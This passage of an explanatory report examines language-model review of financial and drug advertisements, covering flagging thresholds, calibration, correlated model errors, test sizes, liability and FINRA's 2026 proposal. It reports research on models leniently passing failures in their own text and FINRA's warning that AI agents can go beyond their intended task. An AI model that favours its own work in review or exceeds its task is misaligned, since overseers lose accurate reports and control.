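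These penalties are a poor guide to the cost of an average missed violation, because they come from cases that a regulator thought worth pursuing. A fault in an advertisement filed with FINRA normally leads to a letter rather than a fine. An untitled letter from OPDP carries no fine either, though the company has to find and withdraw similar material. No drug company appears to have published what such a withdrawal costs.

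A false alarm does less harm than a missed violation, but it is much more common. Somebody spends perhaps ten minutes on a compliant draft. The firm may then delete a lawful and useful statement if the copywriter accepts the objection, or publish the advertisement late if the copywriter disputes it. For comparison, firms waited 17 business days on average in 2025 for FINRA's staff to review advertisements that had to be filed before use, and FINRA counts removing that delay as a benefit of its July proposal.

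Staff who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss correct flags. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026) describes a firm whose procedures did not explain what compliance associates should evaluate when an automated surveillance system raised an alert, and did not require a supervisor to check their decisions to close alerts. A pre-review tool that raised hundreds of false alarms would make it more tempting to close alerts without clear criteria or a supervisor's check.

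### When to flag a draft

Let *p* be the probability that a draft contains a violation, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the draft is a mistake only if it is compliant, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Passing it is a mistake only if it contains a violation, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_missed. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

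which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_missed)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule that also allows for correct verdicts that cost something. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed violation costs 50, the tool should flag any draft with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of a violation, including one that is 97% likely to be compliant. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

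The two costs can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. Suppose a false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs $15. A ratio of 50 then values a missed violation at $750, which would be right if one miss in a hundred led to a $75,000 penalty and the rest did no harm. Any harm to customers would raise the ratio. The ratio also differs between violations, so a firm would do better with a separate threshold for each requirement than with one for the whole draft. If missing a broken link costs only five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is about 17%. For an undisclosed fatal side effect, a ratio of 1,000 gives a threshold of 0.1%.

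If a person reads every flagged draft at a cost of 1, whether or not it contains a violation, the threshold barely changes, to 1/50. If that person finds only 70% of the violations, reading a draft is less valuable and the threshold rises to 1/35, or 2.9%.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyses a choice between two automatic decisions and a manual review. Suppose a tool can also return drafts to the copywriter automatically, and that returning a compliant draft costs 5, while a review still costs 1 and a missed violation 50. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to pass drafts with less than a 2% chance of a violation, automatically return those above 80%, and have a person review the rest.

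All these thresholds require *calibrated* probabilities, which means that about 2 in 100 drafts scored at 2% contain a violation. Suppose a model scores a group of drafts at 1%, but 5% of them contain violations. The rule passes them all, at an expected cost of 2.5 per draft, when flagging them would have cost 0.95.

Language models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more.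 Fable 5's confidence varied more, but in one condition it was right on only 13 (65%) of the 20 answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence.

These tests measure a model's confidence in the answer it chose, which should rarely fall below 25% when there are four options. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can distinguish a draft with a 1% chance of a violation from one with a 5% chance. A firm would have to test that on its own drafts.

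Calibration also depends on prevalence. A tool calibrated on a test set in which half the items are violations will give scores that are too high for ordinary drafts. Elkan shows how to convert the scores if the violations and compliant items are otherwise like those in the test set. At a prevalence of 13.4%, an unconverted score of 10% means a probability of 1.7%, and the 2% threshold corresponds to an unconverted score of about 11%. If the scores are wrong but still rank drafts in roughly the right order, the firm can instead try several cutoffs on labelled drafts and keep the one whose errors cost least.

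### A thousand drafts

Suppose that a firm sends 1,000 drafts through a tool and that 134 of them (13.4%) contain a violation, the same share that FINRA's staff found noncompliant among advertisements with fund rankings or comparisons. The table applies two sets of published error rates to this prevalence and to a lower and a higher one. Capital One's best detector had a recall of 74% and a specificity of 59%, the latter calculated from its other scores. Roche's combined system had a recall of 97.5% and a specificity of 43.8%.

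| Violations in 1,000 drafts | Error rates | Caught | Missed | Compliant drafts flagged | Violations among cleared drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Capital One | 37 | 13 | 390 | 2.3% |
| 50 | Roche | 49 | 1 | 534 | 0.3% |
| 134 | Capital One | 99 | 35 | 355 | 6.4% |
| 134 | Roche | 131 | 3 | 487 | 0.9% |
| 400 | Capital One | 296 | 104 | 246 | 22.7% |
| 400 | Roche | 390 | 10 | 337 | 3.7% |

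The figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because neither test used real advertisements. A language model wrote the violations in Capital One's test. Roche's test used descriptions of AI systems, and its rates partly reflect a person's decisions.

Capital One's rates also apply to one requirement at a time. If errors were independent, a tool with those rates that checked ten requirements would raise at least one false alarm on 99.5% of compliant drafts.

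The total costs below assume that a false alarm costs 1, a missed violation costs 50, and people correct every violation the tool flags. The last column is for a firm that has people read every draft.

| Violations in 1,000 drafts | Capital One's rates | Roche's rates | Flag every draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,040 | 596 | 950 |
| 134 | 2,097 | 654 | 866 |
| 400 | 5,446 | 837 | 600 |

If a missed violation costs as much as 50 false alarms, clearing drafts automatically at Capital One's rates always costs more than reading everything. At Roche's rates, it saves money at the two lower prevalences but not when 40% of drafts contain violations, because the ten missed violations then cost more than reading the 263 compliant drafts that the tool clears. At a prevalence of 13.4%, reading everything becomes cheaper than using a tool with Roche's rates once a missed violation costs more than about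 113 false alarms. For a tool with Capital One's rates, the threshold is about 15.

A tool too inaccurate to clear drafts may still be useful for its comments. But if 13.4% of drafts contained violations, nearly four in five of the drafts that either tool flagged would be compliant.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of violations, another misses 5%, and the firm acts on a flag from either. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.5% of violations (0.10 × 0.05). If the weaker reviewer also misses everything the better one misses, together they miss 5%, and adding the weaker reviewer catches no additional violations.

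Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates *m₁* and *m₂* and a correlation *ρ* between the two reviewers' errors,

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

| Correlation between errors | Missed by both, per 1,000 violations |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 |
| 0.26 | 22 |
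| 0.36 | 29 |
| 0.69 (the most these miss rates allow) | 50 |

The two middle values are the average correlations Gorbett and colleagues found between pairs of models' verdicts on whether simple claims were true. They were 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The researchers read these verdicts from the models' internal activity, but the correlation between written answers was similar, at 0.25 overall.

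Pairing models from different families helped little. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families, but with a second way of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was higher for different families. Differences in the models' individual accuracy mattered more than the difference in correlation. A firm choosing a second model should therefore check how many violations it misses before considering who made it.

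Adding more models has the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test.

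A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. On questions about Colombian law, 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

A firm could use several models and flag a draft whenever any of them flags it, but it would then get every model's false alarms. Two tools with Capital One's rates and independent errors would together miss 9 of the 134 violations, compared with 35 for one tool. They would also flag 565 of the 866 compliant drafts, compared with 355 for one tool.

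Firms can detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A firm could do the same with "this draft states the maximum sales charge" and "this draft does not state the maximum sales charge". The method misses errors when both models consistently give the wrong answer, so passing the test does not show that the models are right.

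A second check that works differently from the first is more likely to make different mistakes. A text search for a required sentence cannot misinterpret a rule, and an employee with the fund's accounts can catch a wrong return figure that two models without them would accept.

### When one model writes and reviews

A model that reviews an advertisement it wrote is especially likely to miss its own errors. If in December 2026 a model wrongly treats FINRA's new exception for projections as already in force, it may write "The fund aims to earn 8% a year" for Larkfield's public website and then approve the sentence for the same reason. Its review adds no protection against this mistake, even if it reviews other people's drafts accurately.

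Models may also be more lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether texts met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. They compared how often each model wrongly passed failures in its own text and in text from unrelated models. One large Qwen model was 1.3 times as likely to pass a failure in its own text as one in an unrelated model's text. GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5, but that estimate was uncertain enough that GPT-5 may have no bias.

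At a ratio of 1.3, a reviewer that misses 10% of violations in other models' drafts would miss 13% in its own. On computer code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, but two other models showed no such bias. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a model that writes better than its rivals should rate its own work higher. Pombal and colleagues avoid that problem by counting only failures that a program had confirmed. But a model may also pass its own failure because it misinterprets the requirement both when writing and when checking, which has the same effect on a compliance department as favouritism.

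Running the review in a new session is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model look for them. A review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the new session's score. Even the review in a new session found only 27% of the errors.

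Financial firms face the same problem when people review their own work. Ruscoe (2026) reports in *FINRA Fines Firm For Letting Execs Supervise Themselves* that a small broker-dealer agreed to pay $125,000 to settle claims, including that it let certain principals review their own electronic communications.

### How many drafts a test needs

A firm can claim with 95% confidence that its tool misses fewer than 1% of violations if it tests the tool on about 300 violating drafts and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of the tool catching all of *n* violations would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If the tool misses any violations, the firm needs to test more drafts to support the same claim.

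| Misses in the test | Violating drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Only drafts with violations count towards these totals. If 13.4% of drafts contain violations, the firm would need to label about 2,230 randomly chosen drafts to find 299 with violations, and if 5% do, it would need to label nearly 6,000. Planting violations in compliant drafts is quicker, but the result depends on whether they are as hard to spot as real ones.

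A good tool can easily fail such a test. If it misses one violation in 200, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299, so a firm that expects a miss rate close to its target should plan for a larger sample. Neither Capital One's test nor Roche's supports a claim of this kind. Capital One's test included enough violations (2,162), but the detector missed about a quarter of them. Roche's system missed only 2 of 80 violations, but that sample is too small to rule out a true miss rate of nearly 8%.

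The calculation assumes that the labels are right and that the test drafts are independent examples of what the firm will review. Three hundred versions of one template with the same missing sentence are closer to one example than to 300. A tool that catches 299 missing disclosures could still be bad at spotting exaggerated claims, so the firm needs a separate sample for each kind of violation it wants to measure. It also has to repeat the test when the model or the rules change.

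A firm or vendor might instead report the share of *cleared* drafts that contain violations, which is easier to keep low. If only 1% of drafts contain a violation, a tool with Capital One's rates would miss about a quarter of the violating drafts, yet more than 99.5% of the drafts it cleared would be compliant.

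## Who answers for the advertisement when a model reviews it

A US broker-dealer answers for a misleading advertisement even if one language model wrote it and another approved it. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09, 2024) explains that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and the notice created no new duties. A promise of steady growth, for example, breaks Rule 2210 whether a copywriter or a program wrote it.

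The use of a model as a reviewer falls under a different rule, Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. If a language model is part of that system, FINRA expects the firm's written procedures to address the model's accuracy and reliability, among other things. This also applies to tools the firm buys, including AI features a vendor builds into software the firm already uses.

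A firm can break one of these rules without breaking the other. A single misleading advertisement would breach Rule 2210, but Larkfield's supervision might still be reasonable if the firm had tested its tool well and had people check the results. If Larkfield never tested the tool, FINRA could object to its supervision even if every advertisement so far had been compliant.

### Drug companies and British approvers

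US drug law makes a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor responsible for its advertising. If an advertisement misleads or omits required information, the drug counts as "misbranded", and selling a misbranded drug is an offence even if nobody intended to mislead. The FDA does not appear to have issued rules on AI review of promotional material, so this general law applies.

Executives can also be personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. Prosecutors have applied the same principle to drug promotion. In 2007 three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to misbranding over the company's misleading marketing of OxyContin, without admitting they knew about it. Such prosecutions are rare, but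 they suggest that an executive could be liable for a violation that a review tool missed, even without knowing about it.

In Britain, under the FCA's outsourcing rules, an authorised firm that approves financial promotions for others generally remains fully responsible for its obligations even if it hands important work to a supplier. The FCA can also act against the senior manager in charge of the area if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The regulator has criticised approvers for relying on third-party templates, and it would probably take a similar view of one that relied on a tool's output.

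The signatory for a British drug advertisement has the most personal duty, because the certificate records their own belief about material they have examined. A signatory who certifies the Ostrevan leaflet without reading it, because the tool flagged no problems, has signed something untrue even if the leaflet is faultless. Complaints under the industry's code are made against the company, which also answers for agencies working on its behalf. But signatories are usually doctors or pharmacists, and their professional regulators expect them to take reasonable steps to check what they sign.

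### The firm, the approver and the vendor

| | Main duty | If the tool misses a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Publish compliant advertisements; choose, test and monitor its tools | The regulator acts against the firm |
| Named approver | Judge the advertisement competently and honestly | The approver may face discipline if the review was not reasonable |
| Tool's vendor | Supply what the contract promises | The firm may have a claim for its losses |

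A contract can make the vendor pay for some of the damage, but the firm remains responsible to the regulator. Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind its tool overnight, and the tool stops flagging missing expense ratios. If the contract does not require the vendor to announce such changes, Larkfield may have no claim against the vendor, yet it still has to explain the faulty advertisements to FINRA. A firm should ask for notice of every model change and enough time to repeat its tests.

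How far an approver may rely on a tool depends on what the tool checks. Having software confirm that a page links to BrokerCheck delegates only a simple search, but a principal who lets a model decide whether a photograph makes a risky fund look safe has delegated the judgement that the principal's signature is supposed to represent.

### FINRA's proposal

FINRA's proposal in Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on July 9, 2026, would change who must review an advertisement before publication, but not who is responsible for it. Each firm would write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, for deciding which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. Firms already supervise communications to institutional investors in much the same way.

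FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and firms may add their own:

- how complex the product is, and how well the firm knows it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared or endorsed the communication
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services
- whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another company
- whether it seems tailored to a particular audience or person
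- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the method of distribution
- any history of problems with similar products, services or methods

The Larkfield advertisement promotes a fund, quotes its performance and appears on a public website, so a cautious firm would still require advance approval. But the factors have no weights or thresholds, and another firm might decide that an advertisement for an ordinary mutual fund could run after an automated check.

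A firm that lets some communications go out without advance review would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. It would also have to keep evidence that it followed the procedures and show that evidence to FINRA on request.

FINRA proposes to keep its general content standards unchanged and rely on them in place of some detailed requirements for communications that recommend securities, such as disclosing any financial stake the author has in those securities. That would make automated review of these communications harder, because a program can check for a required disclosure more easily than it can judge whether leaving it out misleads anyone.

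A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use and approve an advertisement before the firm files it with FINRA. But firms can file most fund advertisements up to ten business days after first use, so if Larkfield's procedures allowed it, the advertisement could apparently run for two weeks before a principal saw it.

A new firm's year of compulsory advance filing would start when it first files instead of when it becomes a member. About 60% of the firms that filed in their first year waited at least 91 business days to do so, which left FINRA much less than a year of their advertising to review.

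FINRA says that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system "provided they are vetted, tested and monitored". This condition appears in FINRA's discussion of the proposal, not among the eight factors, and FINRA does not specify a testing method or a maximum error rate. It does suggest that firms consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate an AI tool.

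Under the proposal, a model could not replace a principal where the firm's procedures require one, but it could be the only reviewer before publication in the other categories. FINRA accepts that oversight of some communications may decrease, but expects no material loss of investor protection. Its notice contains no figures on how often AI tools miss violations.

### The comments and what has happened since

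The comment period ended on September 11, 2026. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* supports the proposal without conditions. Mannello, who supervises advertising at the broker-dealer Osaic, says the current rule often requires the same level of review for communications with very different risks.

Other supporters wanted more detail. Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, asks how FINRA would judge a programme that reviews material after publication. If an employee produces many podcasts, for example, must the firm listen to each one to assess its risk, or may it rely on a documented sample? The answer is not in the proposal, and a firm that guesses wrong might find out only when FINRA examines it.

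Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, wants firms to supervise the model instead of each message. Gupta works in model risk, the field concerned with losses from faulty models, and proposes adopting US banking's methods for managing that risk. Before using a model to write communications, a firm would test it for violations of Rule 2210, including omitted risk disclosures. The firm would then monitor live output, set thresholds that trigger human review, and have people outside the department that uses the model assess it.

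The International Council for Derivative Trading, or ICFDT (2026), wants firms' records to identify the person who validated AI-generated material or supervised its validation. Otherwise, it argues, firms will assess the qualifications of "whoever pressed the button". The council issues professional credentials and discloses that it would benefit if FINRA gave them more weight, but a firm could keep such records without requiring any credential.

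None of these four commenters represents investors. In its *Comment Letter Regarding FINRA Regulatory Notice 25-04* (2025), PIABA, the group of investors' lawyers that later opposed the projections exception, objected to reliance on technological tools for supervision. That letter concerned branch office inspections and came a year before the advertising proposal, so it indicates only how the group might respond.

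FINRA does not appear to have sent a final version to the SEC, which would have to approve it. Principals therefore still have to approve retail communications in advance, with the existing exceptions. The SEC's October decision on projections concerned a separate change to Rule 2210.

FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of its member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). That figure covers every kind of use, and the most common use FINRA had identified a year earlier was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

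The new report singles out AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human involvement. FINRA warns that they can go beyond their intended task, compound their own errors and be hard to audit. It suggests giving them narrow access to the firm's systems, keeping detailed logs of what they do, and making clear who can shut them down.

### Arguments for delegating more

One argument is that there are now too many communications for people to read. When a model drafts ten thousand of them, Gupta writes, "reviewing any one of them is theater". Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, about a working year. If the firm instead tests the system that writes them and finds a fault, one correction can fix all ten thousand. FINRA has reasoned similarly about trading. In July it proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve late allocations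 of investment advisers' bulk orders, on the grounds that the approval has limited use in an automated environment.

But the firm chooses how many versions to publish, and it doesn't have to use ten thousand just because it can write them. People could approve a few dozen headlines and risk statements, and ordinary software could then combine them in permitted ways only. Testing the system also finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. Larkfield might test thoroughly for promissory wording and never learn that its model ignores photographs.

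Supporters of delegation can also argue that it makes review more consistent. Two principals may disagree about whether a risk statement is prominent enough, and a copywriter may learn to send drafts to the more lenient one. With a model, the firm can apply the same instructions to every draft and test it on borderline examples in advance.

Models are less consistent than this suggests, since a verdict can change when somebody rewords the rule or the vendor updates the model. A consistent model can also repeat the same mistake. If it treats a footnote as always acceptable for a risk warning, it will pass every advertisement with that fault, whereas ten human reviewers would be unlikely to all make that mistake. Consistency is useful only if the firm has checked that the model's usual answer is right.

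The best argument for FINRA's proposal is that principals could spend more time on risky material. ICFDT points out that under uniform approval, principals give a routine market commentary the same attention as a solicitation for a complex product. Suppose a principal has 100 hours a month for 600 drafts, or ten minutes each. If 480 are low-risk and the principal reads only a tenth of those, still at ten minutes each, the other 120 can get 46 minutes each, enough time to open the fund's accounts and check the figures.

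This works only if the firm sorts the drafts correctly and does not use the saved time to reduce its compliance staff. Sampling is also a weak safeguard against rare violations. If ten of the 480 low-risk drafts contain a violation, a random 10% sample will miss all ten about one month in three. The principal would then see a clean sample even though ten communications with violations had gone out.

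### Arguments against

The first danger is that a principal will sign off on advertisements without really reviewing them. Suppose a principal receives 300 drafts, each with a green tick from the tool, and approves them all in an hour, or 12 seconds per draft. The file would show the principal's name and a date for each draft, just as if the principal had read it. Investors would gain almost nothing from the approval, and the principal could be blamed for errors that nobody could have caught at that speed.

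Human approvers also signed things too quickly before language models existed, and FINRA's proposal could reduce the problem by requiring fewer signatures. If nobody will actually read a draft, recording that a tool checked it is more honest than collecting a principal's signature. Principals must then spend enough time on the drafts that still need approval, which an examiner could check by comparing the number of approvals with the hours available. Naming the person who validated the tool, as ICFDT suggests, only partly makes up for the missing signature, because that person can explain how the firm tested the tool but not why a particular advertisement was acceptable.

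A second objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its verdict. The model may also misinterpret the rule, as in the tests on Dutch influencers' posts. A hurried supervisor may then trust the verdict more because the explanation is fluent, even though it is bad.

The defence is that a supervisor can judge an argument without knowing what produced it, as with a memo from a junior lawyer. If the tool flags a draft for quoting a return without the expense ratio, the principal can check this against the rule and the draft. This defence works for flags about specific facts, but is weaker for a claim that an advertisement gives too favourable an impression. It fails when the tool passes a draft without comment, because there is no argument to examine. A firm can partly solve that by having the tool list each requirement it checked and quote the words that satisfy it.

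Finally, critics can object that nobody may be able to explain a decision. Suppose an investor who lost money asks why the fund's page said nothing about risk. The compliance officer replies that the tool passed it, the principal remembers only the green tick, and the vendor will not disclose how the model works. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its previous oversight report, warned that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace. A human reviewer can at least answer questions about what they considered.

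People's explanations are imperfect too, especially months later. But a firm can test a model in a way it cannot test a person, by resubmitting the same draft with a risk warning added or the photograph removed to see whether the verdict changes. If answers vary between runs, it can repeat each version 50 times. These tests require the same model and instructions, and vendors withdraw old models, so a firm that cannot keep access to a model needs particularly complete records of what it did at the time.

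### Records that an outsider could follow

FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. These suggestions don't amount to a detailed standard, and they cover only part of what an examiner would need to reconstruct a decision about an advertisement.

| Record | What an examiner could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The draft as submitted, with images and supporting documents | What the tool and the reviewers could see |
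| Model, version and settings | Whether a change of model explains the verdict |
| Instructions and rule text, with the dates on which the rules apply | Which rules the tool applied |
| List of requirements checked | Whether the tool ever considered the relevant one |
| Complete output, including errors and unreadable answers | What it flagged, passed or failed to process |
| Response to each flag, with a name and reason | Who overruled the tool, and why |
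| Faults that people found and the tool missed | Whether the firm knew about a weakness |
| Approver's name, and the time and version approved | Who was responsible for the final decision |
| Advertisement as published | Whether anything changed after approval |

Overrides need a reason that somebody else can check. An examiner learns very little from "Not applicable," but anyone can confirm a reason like "The expense ratio is in the text box below the chart," which takes a few more seconds to write. A firm may also have to change its tool's default settings, since Veeva's Quick Check Agent discards its flags unless a user saves them as comments.

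Suppose Larkfield loads FINRA's new exception for projections into its tool on January 25, 2027, a week before the exception takes effect. On January 28 the tool passes a web page that gives an 8% target return and the assumptions and risks behind it. A principal approves the page, and it goes live that afternoon. In June, an examiner asks why the firm published a target return while the ban was still in force.

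If Larkfield saved only the verdict, it might run the page through the tool again in June. The tool would pass it under the rules then in force, and the firm could wrongly conclude that there had been no mistake. If Larkfield had also saved the rule text and its date, it could see that somebody had loaded the text too early, the model had applied the text it received, and the principal had not noticed. Larkfield would still be responsible for the page, but it could find every other draft the tool had reviewed between January 25 and January 31.

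It is less clear which of these records the law already requires. Broker-dealers must keep business communications, and Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out an argument that a prompt to a public AI system counts as one, because it goes to an outside company whose employees may monitor or review it. The argument is weaker when the firm runs the model on its own computers, because no outsider receives the prompt.

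Complete records also carry a legal risk, because if a reviewer dismissed a correct flag and the advertisement later misled investors, the log becomes evidence against the firm. Business Law Today also cites a recent court decision that using generative AI can invalidate attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. A drug company's legal reviewer who pastes advice about the Belmirol comparison into a public chatbot might therefore have to disclose it in a lawsuit. The company can reduce this risk by keeping legal advice out of the prompts, but deleting the review logs would leave it unable to show how it had supervised the tool.

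An agent that both checks and edits drafts needs a fuller log. If it rewrites a headline, checks its own wording and sends the result to the website, the firm must record each version and each action, or the approved draft may not match what the public saw. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include keeping them out of trading and payment systems. The equivalent for an advertising agent would be to deny it access to the publishing system, so that a person has to release the final version.
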